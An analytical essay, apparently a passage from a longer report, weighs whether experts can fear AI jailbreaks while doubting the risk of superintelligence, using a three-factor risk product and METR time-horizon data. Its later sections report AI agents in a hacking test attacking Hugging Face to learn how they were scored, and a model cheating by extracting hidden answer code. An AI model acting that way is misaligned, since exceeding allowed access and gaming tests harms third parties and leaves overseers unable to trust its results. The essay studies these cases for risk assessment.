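Robinson's change of mind is more informative than a warning from someone who arrived worried. But Talking Points Memo suspects that anyone who spends three years at a company absorbs some of its assumptions. He also isn't a programmer or data scientist, so his evidence is mostly about how OpenAI works and what its technical staff believe.

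### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics think AI companies benefit from frightening people. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of resistance to technology, tells NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that the story of an all-powerful AI helps companies that need immense investment. Both say such talk draws attention away from the damage AI already does, such as data centres' strain on water and electricity supplies.

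Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. He writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself and that earlier warnings never came true. These claims were too sweeping by October 2026, when AI was doing a measurable share of AI research and agents had attacked a real company.

The charge that fear is a sales pitch is weak when applied to Coxon. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He also said that executives sound calmer in public than in private, and one would expect the reverse if they were using fear to sell.

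The newsletter Big Technology replies more broadly that warnings of extinction would be a massive failure as marketing, because they encourage politicians to pause AI development and could hurt the companies' share sales. It adds that people who speak out can expect podcast invitations, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Those rewards are a possible motive for Coxon too, but a speculative one compared with the shares he gave up.

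Anthropic's statements are harder to interpret. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus are warnings, including of an existential threat to humanity. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this doesn't prove that the directors are worried about them.

The companies' actions may be more revealing. TechCentral.ie says Anthropic refused to give its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would tell the BBC when their promised outside evaluators would begin. This looks odd for companies that fear a catastrophe. Coxon explains it by saying they feel trapped in a race, but Geoffrey Irving, one of the insiders Palisade interviewed, thinks they exaggerate this and could stop on their own, SMARTmania reports.

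In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes a version of the charge without accusing anyone of lying. He argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who build machines beyond ordinary understanding, and now seems to believe it. Guerrero-Saade's remark about recruitment supports a similar argument. If people who expect superintelligence are the most attracted to these companies, their staff will be sincerely worried whether or not the danger is real.

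This is the best form of the argument, because it explains the private fears as well as the public ones. It means a hundred worried employees are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached the same opinion independently. But it applies less well to Robinson, who arrived as a sceptic, and it can't show that the fears are mistaken.

### Whether sceptics protect their work

Alex Turner is an alignment researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. In RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), he compares people in the industry who call the risks of AI fake to tobacco companies that lied about lung cancer and oil companies that lied about the climate. He puts the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three.

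Some sceptics do have a lot to lose. A ban on superintelligence, or even a long pause, would cost AI companies and their investors a fortune, and researchers whose careers depend on progress may prefer to believe that progress is safe. LeCun in particular benefits if customers and investors decide that language models are a dead end, because AMI Labs is developing the kind of system he recommends.

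The comparison with tobacco fails in an important respect. Tobacco companies hid their own research showing that smoking caused cancer. Nobody has uncovered a hidden study showing that AI will kill everyone, and some of the loudest warnings come from staff at the companies that would lose most from a ban.

The charge of protecting the industry's profits also doesn't fit many of the best-known doubters. Bender, Khlaaf and Marcus are among the industry's harshest critics. They may have reputations to defend after years of taking public positions, but the same is true of Yudkowsky and Soares. Hinton and Bengio's warnings, by contrast, cast doubt on the value of their own life's work, which makes their sincerity easy to believe but doesn't show that they are right.

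Turner has a better point about track records. He told NDTV that fame doesn't make someone a good forecaster, and cited Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who in 2015 compared fear of killer AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. AI has since advanced far faster than that comparison suggested, although nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence. LeCun's prediction that errors would accumulate in long answers has also held up poorly, and readers can see why from the formula without knowing his financial interests.

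## Whether the mixed view is consistent

An expert with no money at stake and an excellent track record can still hold inconsistent beliefs. The mixed view isn't obviously inconsistent, since fearing jailbreaks but not superintelligence is no more contradictory than fearing burglars but not earthquakes. But each way of arriving at the view involves extra assumptions, some of which are hard to defend.

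### Four routes to the mixed view

| Route | What the expert thinks | What she also has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Different causes | Jailbreaks need a malicious person, but a dangerous superintelligence would have to turn on people by itself | Nobody will do great harm with a superintelligence |
| Different dates | Criminals can use jailbreaks now, and superintelligence is decades away | Preparation can wait |
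| Different standards of evidence | Anyone can repeat a jailbreak, but nobody can run a test on a superintelligence | A danger that nobody can test is unlikely |
| Unreliability | AI that makes silly mistakes is nowhere near superhuman | Mistakes on easy tasks show a lack of ability on hard ones |

The distinction between harm that people cause with AI and harm that AI causes on its own is only a reason not to fear a superintelligence acting alone, because someone could still jailbreak one. An expert who relies on this distinction and isn't worried about superintelligence must also think that it is unlikely or that other defences would work.

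The argument from timing depends on forecasts, and some of them changed in 2026. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR found in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, although people still direct the research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

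The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research that year below 50%, and he thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. An expert doesn't have to accept his dates, but if she is calm only because she thinks superintelligence is decades away, she should say what would make her expect it sooner.

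Trusting only repeatable experiments is a reasonable rule for deciding what we know, but a bad way to arrive at a low probability. A lack of evidence leaves the probability uncertain, just as a doctor who has no test for a disease can't conclude that her patient doesn't have it.

### The risk as a product

The superintelligence risk has three parts:

risk = chance that someone builds it by a given date × chance that it escapes control if built × chance of catastrophe if it escapes

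This is simpler than Bengio's formula because it leaves out people who misuse the superintelligence. The figures in the table are invented. The two experts agree on how hard control would be and how bad losing it would be, but they disagree on whether superintelligence will arrive in time to matter.

| | Built by the date | Escapes control | Catastrophe follows | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 30% | 50% | 0.75% |
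| Second expert | 70% | 30% | 50% | 10.5% |
| First expert, middle factor doubled | 5% | 60% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Second expert, middle factor doubled | 70% | 60% | 50% | 21% |

Suppose both experts read that testers have got past every safeguard they attacked, and each decides that a superintelligence is twice as likely to escape control as they had thought. Both experts' estimates of the risk double, but the first expert's is still only 1.5%. She can take failed safeguards as seriously as the second expert does and stay fairly calm, as long as she doubts that superintelligence is coming.

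Confidence in control is a much worse reason to be calm. The second expert would have to put the chance of escape at about 2% to get from 10.5% to 0.75% by changing only that factor. He would then be 98% sure that people can control a machine far smarter than themselves, while believing that they can't get a chatbot to keep refusing harmful requests. He might argue that companies will take much more care with a superintelligence than with a chatbot, but he would need good evidence for that, and so far competition has often pushed companies to take less care.

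He could also reach 0.75% by lowering the last factor to about 3.6%. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a blog post by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, gives a reason to do this. Barak expected AGI within two to four years of writing, and says nobody yet knows how to make AI follow its rules reliably when an attacker supplies part of its input. But he thinks humanity can survive a superintelligence with bad aims, because the damage it could do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. North Korea's more than 50 nuclear bombs might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak argues that society can likewise keep hostile AI in check if the AI systems defending it have more computing power.

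Barak admits that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed". His argument is also weaker if nobody finds a way to make AI follow rules reliably, because the defending systems will then have the same flaw as the attacking ones, and copies of one model are likely to fail in the same way. The last factor is therefore low only if most superintelligent systems stay under control, so his argument needs a fairly low middle factor too.

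The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project must also have relied on the later factors. Their medians were a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, and a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. The other two factors would then multiply to about 0.13%. If the chance of escape were 30%, the chance of catastrophe after an escape would be about 0.4%, which fits the sceptics' view that killing nearly everyone would be very hard. This calculation is rough, because the question about cognitive work set a lower bar than superintelligence.

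Multiplying three best guesses can hide a link between them. Bengio recommends averaging the product over the values each probability might have. Suppose an expert thinks slow and fast progress are equally likely. If progress is slow, she sees a 10% chance of superintelligence by her date and a 20% chance that it would escape, because people would have time to prepare. If progress is fast, her figures are 70% and 60%. Her averages are 40% and 40%, which multiply to 16%. But her own assumptions imply a 22% chance that someone builds a superintelligence and it escapes (half of 10% × 20% plus half of 70% × 60%).

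Experts who think superintelligence is far off can easily make this mistake. They may picture people working out how to control it over several decades. If it arrives by 2035, though, progress will have been much faster than they expected, and people will have had much less time to work out how to control it.

### Whether unreliable AI is incapable AI

Marcus has long cited simple failures as reasons to doubt what AI can do. In 2025 some people used METR's results to predict that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take a person over an hour. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus found this implausible for systems that might fail to circle the r's in "strawberry".

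METR's time horizons, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are a way to test this reasoning. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by timing them, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it gives an 80% chance. Neither horizon measures how long the AI works, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

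If *h* is the 50% horizon, a curve of this kind gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as:

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *s* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply an *s* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This last figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

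| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew at least sevenfold and the 80% horizon more than ninefold. The growth was probably somewhat smaller, because METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon on those tasks is about three hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

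The gap between the columns is the difference between what a model can often do and what it can do reliably. Anyone who judged GPT-5 only by its 80% horizon would have thought it could handle less than half an hour's work, but it completed much longer tasks about half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI agents often had more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

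Not all of the gap is due to inconsistency, though. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, six attempts per task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%. More attempts would hardly help, because the remaining failures would almost all be on tasks it never solved.

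Both horizons have risen, which is a problem for anyone who treats unreliability as a lasting sign of incapacity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to AI systems becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

Unreliability also matters more for some uses than for others. A power company can't let a system that fails one time in five run its network, but an AI developer can have a model try an experiment six times and keep the version that works, as long as someone can tell which one that is. Unreliability is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run important services unsupervised, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will speed up AI research.

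### Where the horizons mislead

METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that the best models can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, but Lee reports a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. That range is too wide to tell how much better it was than the model before it.

Cheating causes a different problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts the attempts that involved cheating.

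A tenfold rise in the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early rise from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 with o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, was mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably looked more impressive than it was. But the growth in the 50% horizon since GPT-5 has all been above 30 minutes, so this correction is not a reason to dismiss the recent gains.

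The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. METR agrees that this makes them unrealistic, and says its 8-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in 8 hours than to what an experienced one could.

AI does much worse on real work. Naam estimates that it reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and impossible requests. He thinks charts based on METR's tasks overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 30.

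But AI is improving at real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents completed an estimated 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

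OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take a person two to four hours, but Naam estimates that the task length for 80% success is 16 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. On METR's tests, the tasks GPT-5 could complete 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it could complete half the time. The gap between what agents can do reliably and what they can do half the time therefore seems wider on real projects than in tests, although this comparison mixes two methods of calculation.

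METR has now added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models did worse when success depended on judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. On this kind of task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rates models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

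These results are a far better reason for doubt than AI's miscounting of the letters in "strawberry". They also suggest that Marcus was right to doubt the 2025 prediction. About a year after people made it, OpenAI's agents could do only around a quarter of two- to four-hour research tasks alone. But that share doubled in the next seven months. Someone who judged AI by its silliest mistakes would have had no reason to expect that. The poor results on judgement are a good reason to lower the first factor in the product, but they don't by themselves justify putting it near zero.

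### Whether jailbreaks and misalignment share a cause

An expert with good reasons for a low first factor still needs a realistic estimate of the middle one, and Kokotajlo and others argue that today's failures should raise that estimate. Jailbreaks work because refusal training doesn't carry over to every new situation. If developers use similar training to give a more powerful AI its aims, those aims may also fail to carry over. Barak defines alignment as doing the right thing even in situations unlike the training data. He doubts that safety methods with no sign of success on current models will work on future ones.

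A sceptic can reply that a jailbroken model is obeying the attacker and hasn't developed an aim of its own. If anything, it is too obedient. Jailbreaks also tend to come from people who try a great many inputs until one works, and an ordinary user would rarely find one by accident. That rarity is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because a system with bad aims could itself search for weaknesses in whatever people use to supervise it.

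If the two problems share a cause, jailbreaks are relevant to the middle factor, but they wouldn't necessarily double it. Suppose the chance of escape is 50% if the problems share a cause and 10% if they don't. An expert who thinks both possibilities are equally likely gets 30%, as in the table. If new jailbreaks make her 80% sure of a shared cause, her estimate rises to 42%. With the other figures unchanged, the first expert's risk rises from 0.75% to about 1%, and the second expert's from 10.5% to nearly 15%. If she were certain of a shared cause, the middle factor would still rise only to 50%.

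If jailbreaks are bad news about alignment, better resistance to them can be good news, depending on how the company achieved it. Much of Fable 5's protection comes from its filters, and a better filter doesn't show that the underlying model has learned anything. It would be more encouraging if a model kept refusing with its filters switched off.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was neither a jailbreak nor the work of a superintelligence. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and nobody had persuaded them to drop a refusal or told them to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

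A worried expert can see instrumental convergence at a small scale here. The agents went after information about the scoring that would help with their task, in a way nobody had approved. Their abilities were far short of superintelligence. OpenAI also didn't work out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

A calmer expert can answer that these agents were being tested on hacking, so their hacking isn't surprising. Like LeCun, she can blame the sandboxes and expect engineers to build better ones. Trying to get a high test score is also very different from seeking power, and people contained the agents before anything catastrophic happened.

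The two readings are compatible because they concern different factors. The attack is relevant to the middle factor because it shows that AI can get out of the place where a company meant to keep it. The limited damage is some evidence that the last factor is low, but only for systems of this ability. A superintelligence might not leave people a week to work out what had happened. The explanation that OpenAI built bad sandboxes is comforting only if companies will be more careful with more powerful systems. Well over half of the agents took part in the attack, which also counts against Barak's hope that well-behaved AI will reliably outnumber the rest.

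METR had seen milder behaviour of the same kind in June. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Nobody had jailbroken it, although METR thinks the prompts in its test setup can affect how often a model cheats.

Anyone with the mixed view has to decide what to call such cases. If she calls them unreliability, her concern about present systems should cover much more than jailbreaks. If she calls them a loss of control, she should raise her middle factor. While this question was still unsettled, the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and it rose faster after the attack.

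### Disasters without superintelligence, and small risks of large ones

An expert can put the superintelligence risk at 0.75% and still think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than that, because a person with a jailbroken model might cause one first. If she gives that a 2% chance, her total is about 2.7%, most of it unrelated to superintelligence. Bengio argues that a few people with violent or misguided aims are enough to cause major harm if they have access to a very dangerous technology. The mixed view is still consistent, but someone who hears that she isn't worried about superintelligence could wrongly conclude that her P(doom) is tiny.

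How likely such a disaster is depends partly on what happens after a safeguard fails. Barak thinks detecting dangerous users matters more than refusing them. Suppose a model wrongly answers 5% of a criminal's harmful requests. After 60 attempts, he has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Now suppose a monitoring system notices 5% of his requests. After 60 attempts, it has a 95% chance of having noticed at least one. Many tries help the attacker against refusals and help the defender against monitoring. (The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and someone would still have to investigate the alert in time.)

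Some people will say that a 0.75% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is already far too high, because it means 60 million expected deaths. Bengio makes this argument, saying that even a small probability deserves serious attention because the loss could be so large. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save six million lives in expectation, so it would be worth a great deal of money.

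The best reply is that nobody knows whether such a programme exists, whereas engineers can already test fixes for jailbreaks. Many imaginable disasters also combine a tiny probability with enormous losses, and no government could pay to prevent them all. That objection is fair for a risk of one in a billion, but not for one of 0.75%, which is higher than people accept from aircraft or nuclear plants. Someone who believes that figure can reasonably put jailbreaks first but would have trouble justifying no work at all on superintelligence.

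### Fearing superintelligence but not jailbreaks

Some people hold the opposite view and fear superintelligence but not jailbreaks. In his FAQ from the GPT-4 period, Bengio warned about superhuman AI systems but called existing systems that are neither superhuman nor general-purpose "already safe (but not always fair and accurate)". Barak writes that a hostile user of a chat model could at worst get information that is also available online. A jailbreak of a weak model may well do little harm, so it was consistent to worry little about jailbreaks then and still fear later, more capable systems.

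Fearing superintelligence but not jailbreaks gets harder to justify as models improve. On the way to superintelligence, companies will probably build systems that are nearly as capable, and a jailbreak of one of those could be very dangerous. Barak expects attacks on AI agents, which take in material from many sources, to do serious real-world damage. The mixed view doesn't have the same difficulty, because an expert can worry about jailbreaks in current models without expecting anything more powerful.

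There are two ways around the problem. AI might jump from modest ability to superintelligence so quickly that criminals have no time to use the models in between. Or companies might keep their most powerful systems to themselves, so the public never gets to jailbreak them. The second is already partly true, since METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models Anthropic hadn't released. But companies also sell access to very capable models, and people jailbreak those. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 can't dismiss jailbreaks on the grounds that today's models are too weak to do much harm, because her own forecast implies that next year's models will be strong enough.
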